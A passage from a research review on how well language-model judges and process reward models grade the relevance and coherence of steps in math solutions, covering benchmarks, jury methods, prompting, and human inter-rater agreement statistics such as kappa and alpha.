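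The models also missed more flaws in competition problems than in grade-school ones. Sun and colleagues report that a process reward model with 7 billion parameters caught 76% of the flaws in grade-school solutions and 74% in competition solutions. On problems from a newer collection, the figures were 64% and 58%. Difficulty therefore affected this model less than the choice of collection did.

These results suggest that models newer than GPT-4o still struggle to judge coherence. They provide little evidence about relevance, because none of the four flaws is a true step that the solution doesn't need. The researchers also made the flaws by rule or with a model's help, and a random shuffle is probably easier to notice than a natural gap in a hard proof.

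People had trouble with missing steps too. Sun and colleagues asked 195 American adults to judge the grade-school solutions. The adults caught 74.5% of the flawed ones and marked down 17% of the sound ones, but they did little better than chance on solutions with a missing step. One such problem involved a 60-mile bicycle trip with a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. The solution calculated that 40 miles remained after the first stop, then gave the distance between the stops as 25 miles without showing the subtraction of the 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission but passed the solution on the grounds, which many teachers would accept, that the student must have done the subtraction without writing it down.

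A right answer seems to make judges more forgiving. The researchers took solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning that four open models had passed, and added 1 to each final answer. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them, depending on the model. Some rejections are to be expected because the answers were now wrong, but the reasoning was just as flawed when the models passed it.

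This could account for part of the drop that Do and colleagues found, because every solution in their competition set has a right answer. Hiding the later steps does little to prevent the effect, because a strong judge can often work out the answer. If right answers do have this effect, part of the drop in coherence would come from how the set was chosen rather than from its difficulty.

### Knowing the route

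Relevance and coherence may also need knowledge that checking a calculation doesn't. Suppose the question asks for the remainder when 2¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7, and a model writes:

1. 2³ = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1.
2. So 2¹⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 2.

Step 1 is easy to verify, but to identify it as relevant, a judge has to connect it to the fact that 2¹⁰⁰ = (2³)³³ × 2, so the remainder of 2³ determines the answer. A judge without this method may classify the step as an irrelevant fact about 8. The baker's problem has essentially only one route to the answer, and it is nearly explicit in the question.

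If this were the main reason for the drop, giving the judge a route to the solution should help. The best evidence that it does comes from *Rethinking LLM Judges*, which compared ways of prompting five models to grade competition solutions. Asking the judge to compare the solution with a reference answer was the most reliable method. It ranked in the top three for correlation with human grades on all five models, and first on three. However, the models graded whole solutions rather than individual steps, and a reference helps a judge find errors as well as recognize useful steps.

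*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026; a different team from that of *ProcessBench*) gives the judge the route more directly. For each of 150 logic and number problems, a person listed the 2 to 10 assertions that any solution needs. A model judge then checks each step of a trace against the list, accepting any wording. Of the judges compared with human annotators, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with them most closely, with a correlation of 0.64. That is only moderate agreement, so knowing what a solution needs probably doesn't remove the difficulty. The method also has a drawback for grading relevance, because the scoring formula subtracts points when a trace is longer or shorter than the list. This penalizes a valid solution that takes a longer route as well as one that wanders.

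The scores from Do and colleagues don't support this explanation either. If unfamiliar routes were the main obstacle, relevance scores should have fallen the most, but they fell less than half as much as coherence scores.

### Knowing which gaps to allow

Step 2 of the remainder problem tests coherence because it leaves out (2³)³³ × 2. Whether the step counts as coherent depends on what the reader can fill in, as with the baker's missing multiplication. Grade-school solutions leave little to fill in, but competition solutions routinely skip algebra and well-known lemmas.

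A capable judge can go wrong because it fills a gap in the proof without noticing that the writer left it open. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found this problem in all the judges they studied. In one example, a proof covered only some of the cases it needed, but the judge, gpt-oss-120b, made up the missing justification and accepted the proof.

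Pandit and colleagues describe similar mistakes by Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, in judging solutions to olympiad problems. The model accepted steps that human graders rejected. One solution claimed that an equality held in general but had shown it only at a single point. Another left out a case in a proof by cases, and relied on a theorem about how the multiples of a number are spread without saying how the theorem applied.

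Judges may also be too strict about gaps. The scores from Do and colleagues don't show which mistake GPT-4o made more often, because accuracy and macro-F1 don't distinguish between passing incoherent steps and rejecting coherent ones. Reporting the two kinds of mistake separately would help settle this.

### Work that looks roughly right

A judge may also approve a step because it resembles steps that are usually right. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the grading of real students' work. They collected 224 handwritten answers to 14 high-school exam problems on topics such as sequences and derivatives. Experts graded each answer step by step. Four models then graded the same answers, given the reference solution and the marking scheme.

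The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the expert's score exactly on 37.9% of the answers and was off by two points or more on 26.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was off by two points or more on 48.7%. When a second person graded 50 of the answers without seeing the first scores, the two people agreed exactly on 82% and never differed by two points, so the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply.

Mao and colleagues then sorted the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In 26, the disagreement was about how serious an error was, and the judge often gave partial credit for reasoning the student had not done. In 20, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. In the other 18, skipped steps or unusual formatting confused the judge. Mao and colleagues conclude that the judge accepts work that is "roughly correct" where human graders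 want rigor.

They also had models write 224 solutions to the same problems. Gemini's score matched the expert's on 67.6% of these, compared with 37.7% of the students' answers. The other judges also did better on the model-written solutions, though DeepSeek-V3.2 was still off by two points or more on 43.4% of them. Since the problems were the same, their difficulty can't fully explain the judges' errors.

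Judges may do worse partly because students' reasoning is less familiar to them. Mao and colleagues measured how well a small Qwen model could predict each new step in the faulty passages, using the highest probability it gave to any token in that step. This probability was about 0.11 for students' steps and 0.33 for models' steps. Rewriting the students' answers in a different style didn't close the gap in grading, so the judges seem to have trouble with the reasoning, not just the wording.

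Models wrote all the competition solutions that Do and colleagues used, so unfamiliar human reasoning can't explain their result. A preference for plausible-looking work might explain it. Checking a step in a hard proof can take a page of algebra, while redoing a grade-school step takes a moment, so judges may be more likely to go by appearances on hard proofs. But the same preference should also make them worse at judging correctness, and their correctness scores rose.

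### Conventions that nobody states

Experts allow some gaps in research mathematics, including assumptions so common in a field that papers don't mention them. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested judges on 21 model-written proofs from the First Proof challenge, a set of research-level problems. Experts had found 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid.

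Sun's method makes the judge rewrite each step in more detail, listing what the step takes from the proof, what it takes from the wider literature and which routine rules connect them. The step passes only if the judge can complete this expansion and support every outside result with a proof or a precise source. If the judge flags a possible flaw, it must check again whether the flaw is real or only a matter of wording. The table compares this method's results with those of simpler methods, averaged over three runs. A judge got credit on an invalid proof only if it named a faulty step.

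| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 7.33 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4, strict expansion | 8 | 10 |

The strict method caught every invalid proof, but it was no more accurate overall than reading sentence by sentence. The three valid proofs it rejected all relied on assumptions that experts take for granted. One used a subgroup that specialists assume to be linear, meaning that matrices can represent it, although the general definition doesn't require this. The judge accepted this proof when Sun gave it a reference solution and the problem's original conditions. The other two proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix described in the problem as positive semidefinite. That term allows zeros on the diagonal, but researchers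 in the area expect the entries to be positive.

These rejections show why coherence is hard to judge in advanced mathematics. The judge read the definitions correctly and reasoned soundly from them, but it disagreed with the experts because it lacked the unstated assumptions they would fill in. One could also blame the proofs for omitting those assumptions, and Sun argues that the rejections expose ambiguities in the benchmark.

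The sample is too small to rank the methods. A judge that misses one invalid proof in five would still catch all ten about 11% of the time. Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Its training data may have included discussions of these public problems, as Sun suspects, or it may have learned the conventions. Unstated conventions probably matter much less in school competitions, so they are unlikely to explain much of the drop between Do and colleagues' two sets.

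### Problems that are hard to solve

The simplest explanation is that a model has trouble judging solutions to problems it can't solve. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave judges two solutions to the same problem and asked whether the first, the second, both or neither was right. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 90.1% of the time on grade-school problems and 61.2% on competition problems. A linear formula explained 85–93% of the variation in four judges' scores using only how well the judge and the two models that wrote the solutions solved problems themselves.

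Part of that drop occurs because harder problems produce more pairs in which both solutions are wrong. The best judges did worst on those pairs, while they were right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were right. Scores therefore fall even if the judges are no worse at telling good work from bad. When exactly one solution was right, five of the eight judges did better on competition problems. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rose from 64.1% to 70.2%, while Llama 3.1 70B fell from 78.2% to 71.9%. This comparison is also biased, because a competition problem that one of the writing models solved is likely to be one of the easier ones.

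Stephan and colleagues also found signs that the judges relied on how answers were written. When the weaker of two models had the right answer, judges picked it at rates often below 20%. The researchers could predict 70–75% of verdicts from simple features of the writing, such as sequences of parts of speech. This fits what Mao and colleagues found two years later in much stronger models.

The models that Sun and colleagues tested could solve nearly all the problems, but they still accepted many solutions with missing steps. A strong solver may even be more likely to miss a gap, because it can fill the gap easily.

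No single explanation accounts for all the results in Do and colleagues' table. General difficulty and a tendency to accept plausible work should both have lowered the correctness scores, but those scores rose. The explanation that judges allow the wrong gaps fits best, because this affects coherence more than the other two qualities and results from newer judges directly support it. But the makeup of the competition set and inconsistency among its graders could also explain the results, and ruling them out would require an experiment with the same graders on both sets.

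### Finding errors in olympiad proofs

Researchers have tested judges far more on finding errors than on assessing relevance and coherence. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in steps. They kept 200 solutions, 78.5% of them for open-ended problems, such as proofs, where a judge can't simply compare the answer with a memorized one. Mathematicians, most with advanced degrees, labeled each step. A step gets no credit if it relies on an earlier result that the solution hasn't justified.

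One process reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3 at finding the first error in the older *ProcessBench* but only 37.3 in *Hard2Verify*. GPT-5, the best judge in the original study, had a balanced F1 of 85.8 for labeling every step but only 69.7 for identifying the first faulty one. When Pandit and colleagues instead derived the first error from GPT-5's labels for all the steps, the score rose to 75.7. Labeling every step may help a strong judge detect errors, though the same change lowered the scores of several weaker judges.

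In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues ran newer judges on the same 200 solutions. They also tried panels, in which each juror first reads the solution alone and lists its defects. The jurors then debate their lists until they agree or stop making new arguments. A moderator chooses who speaks next and writes up the outcome, but doesn't see the problem or the solution, so its own view of the mathematics is less likely to influence the result.

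| Judge or jury | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| Those four and GLM-5.2, as a jury | 84.4 |
| The same jury without GPT-5.4 | 81.7 |
| Five small and medium open models, as a jury | 80.8 |
| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b, as a jury | 82.3 |

Using a jury helped most when the individual judges were mediocre. Three runs of gpt-oss-120b together scored 13 points higher than the best single run, while the jury that included GPT-5.4 scored barely higher than GPT-5.4 alone. With only 200 solutions, the juries' scores have margins of error of about 3 points, so the best juries and GPT-5.4 are roughly level. The gpt-oss jury cost $12.35 for the whole set, compared with $79.13 for one pass by Claude Opus 4.6. On a second benchmark of long traces, the jury's lead over Opus shrank to 3.1 points (61.5 against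 58.4).

The gain comes mainly from catching more errors. About 81.7% of the steps Opus flagged were bad, but it found only 62.5% of the bad steps. Other judges miss different ones, so pooling every defect that any juror reported worked nearly as well as a debate. The debate scored higher for four of six juries and lower for the other two. A majority vote did 9 to 26 points worse because two jurors seldom flagged the same step. This helps explain why Pandit and colleagues gained almost nothing from a majority vote over many quick runs of a smaller model. Pooling every reported defect would be a poor choice for judges that are too strict, such as the one that rejected the valid research proofs.

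None of these scores measures relevance or coherence as Do and colleagues define them, though the requirement to justify earlier results covers part of coherence. A true remark counts as a good step even if it leads nowhere, and a step that follows logically from an earlier mistake counts as bad.

### Prompts and smaller judges

Judges find errors better when they reason for longer. In Pandit and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. How a judge reasons also seems to matter. *Rethinking LLM Judges* reports that letting models reason freely before grading made little difference to their agreement with people and often made their grades less consistent. Reasoning in a set structure restored the lost consistency and often improved agreement.

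*Rethinking LLM Judges* also found that debates and other multi-step methods did worse than a single well-designed prompt. This seems to contradict the results for juries, but the tasks were different. *Rethinking LLM Judges* measured agreement with grades for whole solutions, while Wang and colleagues counted the faulty steps that a panel located. A panel has an obvious advantage when the task is to find as many faults as possible, because it can pool its members' lists.

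Naik and colleagues tested whether smaller judges can match the strongest ones by having two frontier models and four smaller open models accept or reject human-graded, model-written proofs of olympiad problems. Balanced accuracy, averaged over three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were less consistent, giving the same verdict three times in a row up to 25 points less often. They also accepted more flawed proofs.

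One of the three prompts told judges to check every step rigorously, but this didn't solve the problem. With that prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected many sound ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge going step by step may miss how the overall structure of a proof resolves what looks like a local problem.

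A varied set of prompts worked better. Claude Code, a programming agent, searched for prompts that would make gpt-oss-120b find the actual errors in 140 flawed proofs. With the strictest prompt, the model found the errors in 108 proofs, and with twelve different prompts combined, it found them in all but 3. These prompts were too harsh to use alone, so the agent ran a second search for a balanced set. The resulting method calls the judge twelve times, five with a general prompt and seven with specialized ones, such as one that checks how the proof uses theorems. It accepts a proof if at least eight calls do. With this method, Qwen3.5-35B's score rose from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the benchmarks, above both frontier models.

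One prompt from the first search looks especially useful for judging coherence. It has the judge repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. A judge that tends to fill gaps without noticing has to write down what it filled in, so someone can inspect the missing step. The judge still decides what counts as trivial, and graders are likely to disagree about that.

Very small judges remain weak at locating errors in hard proofs. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) adjusts a model's activations to make it stricter or more lenient, which worked better than prompting alone. With this adjustment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 33.4 out of 100 on *Hard2Verify*, though that was higher than the score of an unadjusted 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The adjusted model also beat a majority vote over eight of its own runs by 2.2 points, using about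 a seventh of the computation.

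## How far people agree on relevance and coherence

When a judge disagrees with human labels, either the judge is wrong or the labels are unreliable. Nobody can yet say which explains the drop in coherence scores on competition problems. Do and colleagues did not report how often the three graders of each benchmark agreed, or explain how they combined the three labels into one. If two mathematics teachers would disagree on many of the same steps, GPT-4o's macro-F1 of 0.696 may be about as good as a third teacher's.

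### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters each pass 95 of 100 steps and give the same label to 92 of them. That sounds like excellent agreement, but the full counts look less impressive:

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 91 | 4 |
| Rater A fails | 4 | 1 |

Each rater failed five steps, and they had only one of those in common. They agree so often mainly because both pass nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

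κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the raters kept their pass rates but chose which steps to pass at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In this case *p*ₑ is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

If two raters pass the same share of steps, kappa equals twice the macro-F1 minus 1. Treating rater A as a judge of rater B's labels gives a macro-F1 of 0.58, lower than GPT-4o's coherence scores of 0.772 on grade-school problems and 0.696 on competition problems. Those GPT-4o scores correspond to kappas of about 0.55 and 0.40. We can't tell whether 0.40 is a failure without knowing the kappa for a pair of teachers.

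Kappa also depends on how common bad steps are. The table shows this for two hypothetical raters working on different sets of steps. Each rater catches 80% of the bad steps and passes 95% of the good ones, and they make their mistakes independently.

| Share of bad steps | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 88% | 0.46 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.18 |

As bad steps become rarer, raw agreement rises but kappa falls sharply. When few steps are bad, most of the steps a rater fails are good ones failed by mistake, and two raters seldom make the same mistake. Researchers often call a low kappa of this kind a prevalence artifact. It doesn't prove that the raters were careless, but it does mean that their labels are a poor guide to which steps are bad, however high the raw agreement.

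*Krippendorff's alpha* applies the same idea to any number of raters and to graded scales. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, ratings of 1 and 5 count as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. Alpha has the same weakness as kappa when nearly all ratings are alike.

### Grades that hardly vary

Yeadon and colleagues ran into this problem in the pilot for their main physics study. After a training video and worked examples, six annotators independently graded 18 solutions. They recorded whether the final answer was correct, where the first error was and what type it was, and whether the solution was coherent. Of the 103 coherence judgments, 92.2% had the same value. This isn't the rate at which annotators agreed, and two people who graded at random in those proportions would still agree about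 85% of the time. The coherence grades carried almost no information, so the main study dropped them, along with the type of error.

The pilot shows how easily a coherence grade can look reliable when it barely distinguishes between solutions. It doesn't show that people can't judge coherence. Frontier models wrote the solutions as numbered steps, so most were probably coherent, and a single grade for a whole solution can hide one bad transition.

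Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step, or 64.3% when a difference of one step counted as agreement. In their discussions, they disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning. Disagreement about the exact step matters for relevance and coherence because Do and colleagues ask for a verdict on every step, and two people may both sense a gap in an argument but blame different steps for it.

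Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may also come from debatable labels. In 19 of the flawed solutions in the main study, the physicists and the debating models both chose the same step as the final label. Judges who saw no reference answer named that step 38.2% of the time, which is still less than half but higher than the 26.1% across all flawed solutions. However, errors that everyone locates in the same place may simply be easier to find.

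### Judges that agree with one another

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* that model judges can agree with one another more than people do. GPT-5.4 assessed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, working from the facts of each case under different prompts. Three senior law students then compared the assessments with the court's own reasoning. For each of the four steps in the court's usual test, such as whether the interference was lawful, they recorded whether the step was present and rated how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5. They also rated each whole assessment for conciseness, meaning the absence of irrelevant information. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the assessments in the same way.

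| Criterion | Agreement among students | Raw agreement among students | Agreement among model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step present | κ = 0.14 | 97% | not reported |
| Comprehensiveness | α = 0.09 | 87% within one point | α = 0.41 |
| Conciseness | α = 0.11 | 91% within one point | α = 0.08 |

Raina and colleagues attribute the students' low agreement coefficients to ratings that clustered at the top of the scale. The judges' agreement on comprehensiveness was higher, but each judge's ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. The researchers therefore conclude that the judges share a pattern of their own and can't replace people.

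The warning is sensible, but the numbers don't show how much of the weak correlation is due to the judges. If one student's ratings have a reliability of 0.09, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of an average over three students at 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or about 0.23, so the average is still mostly noise. Even a judge that scored every step perfectly would correlate with it at only about √0.23, or 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is roughly 70% of that maximum. The calculation is approximate because it mixes different kinds of coefficient, but it suggests that inconsistent human ratings account for a good part of the weak correlation.

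The two alphas for comprehensiveness are also hard to compare because the judges spread their ratings more widely than the students did under every prompt. The difference was largest under the plain prompt, where the standard deviation was 1.44 for the judges and 1.08 for the students. A wider spread leaves more room for agreement beyond chance. If the students' alpha is low because their ratings cluster at the top, that clustering also explains part of the gap between their 0.09 and the judges' 0.41.

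Conciseness is the closest of the three criteria to relevance. The judges agreed with one another on conciseness no better than the students did, partly because some judges were stricter than others. DeepSeek's average ratings were between 4.4 and 4.9, while Claude's were between 3.2 and 4.0, and alpha counts such a difference as disagreement even when two judges rank the assessments in the same order.

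Averages were more stable than single ratings. All three students and all three judges ranked the three prompts in the same order. Unreliable ratings can still support a comparison between two methods if there are enough of them, but they are a weak basis for deciding whether to keep a particular step in a training set.

### Relevance and logic labels in REVEAL

Few projects have published agreement figures for single steps. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) reports them for a benchmark called REVEAL. Three models wrote short solutions to questions such as whether more people visit Taco Bell than Roy Rogers each year. Five people labeled each step for relevance and for whether it stated a fact or drew an inference. They then checked inferences against the earlier steps and facts against passages from Wikipedia.

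Alpha was 0.46 for the logic labels and 0.49 for the fact labels. The logic label is close to what Do and colleagues call coherence, since it asks whether an inference follows from the question and the earlier steps. An alpha of 0.46 is only a little above the kappa of 0.40 implied by GPT-4o's coherence score on competition problems. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the small gap makes it plausible that GPT-4o agreed with the teachers nearly as well as the teachers agreed with one another.

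Jacovi and colleagues report no alpha for relevance. It would have meant little, because 98.6% of the 3,360 steps in the main test set were relevant, leaving only about 47 that were not. They also asked annotators to apply a generous standard, under which a step was relevant if its information "might be helpful". A remark labelled relevant in REVEAL could therefore fail Do and colleagues' stricter definition. The models that Jacovi and colleagues tested as judges all defaulted to calling steps relevant, and the researchers left relevance out of their results table.

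They also set aside every solution containing a step for which no label had the support of at least three annotators. This removed 18% of the solutions, and they tested the judges only on the rest. Contested steps remain even there, because a label can stand on a vote of three to two. In the set they removed, 52 inference steps had low agreement, and Jacovi and colleagues sorted these by what had caused the trouble. A step could have several causes:

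| Source of disagreement | Share of the 52 steps |
|---|---|
| Calculations or units | 42% |
| Unclear references or standards | 31% |
| A faulty inference in an earlier step | 29% |
| Whether the step was relevant | 23% |
| General world knowledge | 15% |

Clearer instructions could resolve some of these disputes, as Jacovi and colleagues suggest. For example, a rule can settle how to mark a step that builds on an earlier mistake. But instructions don't remove all disagreement. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), eight annotators graded steps for relevance, consistency, arithmetic and overall correctness. The researchers had rewritten their guidelines after a pilot, yet agreement varied widely between pairs of annotators, even on arithmetic. The researchers suspect that people have different styles of reasoning. Disagreement over arithmetic, which has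 a right answer, suggests that some annotators also made mistakes.

Measuring agreement within one project can't show whether another project uses different standards. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a science statement that one project marked as necessary and another as unnecessary. Every annotator in each project could have followed the instructions perfectly, and a judge trained on one project's labels would still fail on the other's.

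### The choice of human raters

An automatic judge's measured quality can change a great deal when only the human raters change. The clearest evidence comes from a different task, rating summaries of news articles, in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026). Three experts and five crowd workers had already rated 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues had 17 open models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rate the same summaries.

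They estimated each summary's overall quality with a statistical model that accounts for some raters being stricter than others. The rank correlation between the estimates from the seven larger judges and those from all eight people was 0.41. It rose to 0.69 when they compared the same judges with only the three experts.

The study also asked which ratings remained hard to explain. For summary *i*, rater *r* and quality *d*, the statistical model sets the log-odds of a rating of *c* + 1 rather than *c* at

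θᵢ − ρᵣ − δ*d* − τ*c*,

where θᵢ is the quality of the summary, ρᵣ is the strictness of the rater, δ*d* is how hard it is to score well on that quality, and τ*c* is how hard it is to move up from *c*. The fitted model predicts an average rating for each case. If it predicts 4.2 and the rater gives 3, the rating is off by 1.2. Cong and colleagues averaged these gaps over the raters and called a case hard if its average was above the median for its group, people or models.

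| Quality | Hard for people | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Consistency with the article | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

People's ratings were least predictable on coherence, where the models' ratings were most predictable. This fits Lee and Hockenmaier's view that coherence is more subjective than other criteria, and it resembles the legal study, where the judges were more uniform than the students on comprehensiveness. But coherence in a summary mostly means organization and flow, not whether one step justifies the next. The models were also small, and predictable ratings aren't necessarily good, since a model that gave every summary a 4 for coherence would be very predictable.

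If competition mathematics follows the same pattern, unstable labels would explain why agreement fell more for coherence than for relevance. No one has measured human agreement on those steps, so this is a guess. Unstable labels also can't explain every failure by a judge. Many current judges fail to notice when researchers have shuffled the steps of a sound solution, even though the researchers know the order is wrong without asking anyone.

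### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare the automatic judge with a person doing the same job. With three human raters, the researcher can score each rater's labels against those of each of the other two and average the results, then score the judge's labels against those of all three raters and average those results. If the two averages match, the judge agrees with people as well as they agree with one another.

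Scoring the judge against the majority vote of the three raters and then comparing that score with the agreement between individuals is misleading, because a majority vote is more reliable than a single rater and so raises the judge's score. When 10% of steps are bad, two of the imaginary raters from the table above have a kappa of 0.46 with each other. A judge of exactly the same skill would have a kappa of about 0.61 with the majority vote of three, so it would seem to beat human agreement despite being no better than a human.

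Jacovi and colleagues released all five labels for each step, with anonymous annotator IDs, so anyone could now run this comparison on the logic labels. The same comparison for relevance would require more examples of irrelevant steps.

More incoherent steps would in any case allow a more precise estimate of the share a judge catches. With 40 incoherent steps, the margin of error is up to about 15 percentage points, and with 400 it is up to about 5. If 8% of steps are incoherent, raters would have to label 5,000 to find 400. Jacovi and colleagues report that annotating one step took five to ten minutes, so three raters would need 1,250 to 2,500 hours in total. If half the steps in a set were incoherent, they would need to label only 800, which would take 200 to 400 hours, plus the time spent finding enough incoherent steps to build the set.

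Researchers can find those steps by inserting errors, which takes little effort, but inserted errors are often easier to detect than natural ones. Using a judge to select suspicious steps favors that judge, because the steps it wrongly passes never reach the human raters. A better approach would combine the steps flagged by several different judges with a random sample of the steps none of them flagged. Researchers could then weight the results to match the natural proportions of these steps.

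The instructions also need to specify a reader, since a gap such as the baker's missing multiplication matters more to some readers than to others. For competition problems, the reader might be a student who knows the standard theorems but hasn't seen this problem, and raters would judge whether that student could supply the missing argument in a line or two. Raters can still disagree about what the student could do, but they will be answering the same question.

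Other recurring cases need rules. Yeadon and colleagues settled their main dispute by allowing a model to try an approach and drop it, but counting a false claim made along the way as an error. Jacovi and colleagues do not judge the logic of an inference that follows a faulty one. For relevance, the rules should specify whether a step must be necessary or can merely be helpful, and how to treat a step that only restates the question. The guidelines in *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* allow restated information to be either relevant or irrelevant, which leaves the decision to each annotator. People and automatic judges should see the same amount of the solution, because later steps can change a verdict on relevance.

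Strict rules can raise agreement but miss what the researchers wanted to measure. For example, the rule "a step is coherent if every number it starts from has already appeared" is easy to apply and would catch the jump to 72. Two raters following it would rarely disagree, but both would pass a proof that leaves out its central argument, as long as it introduced no new numbers.
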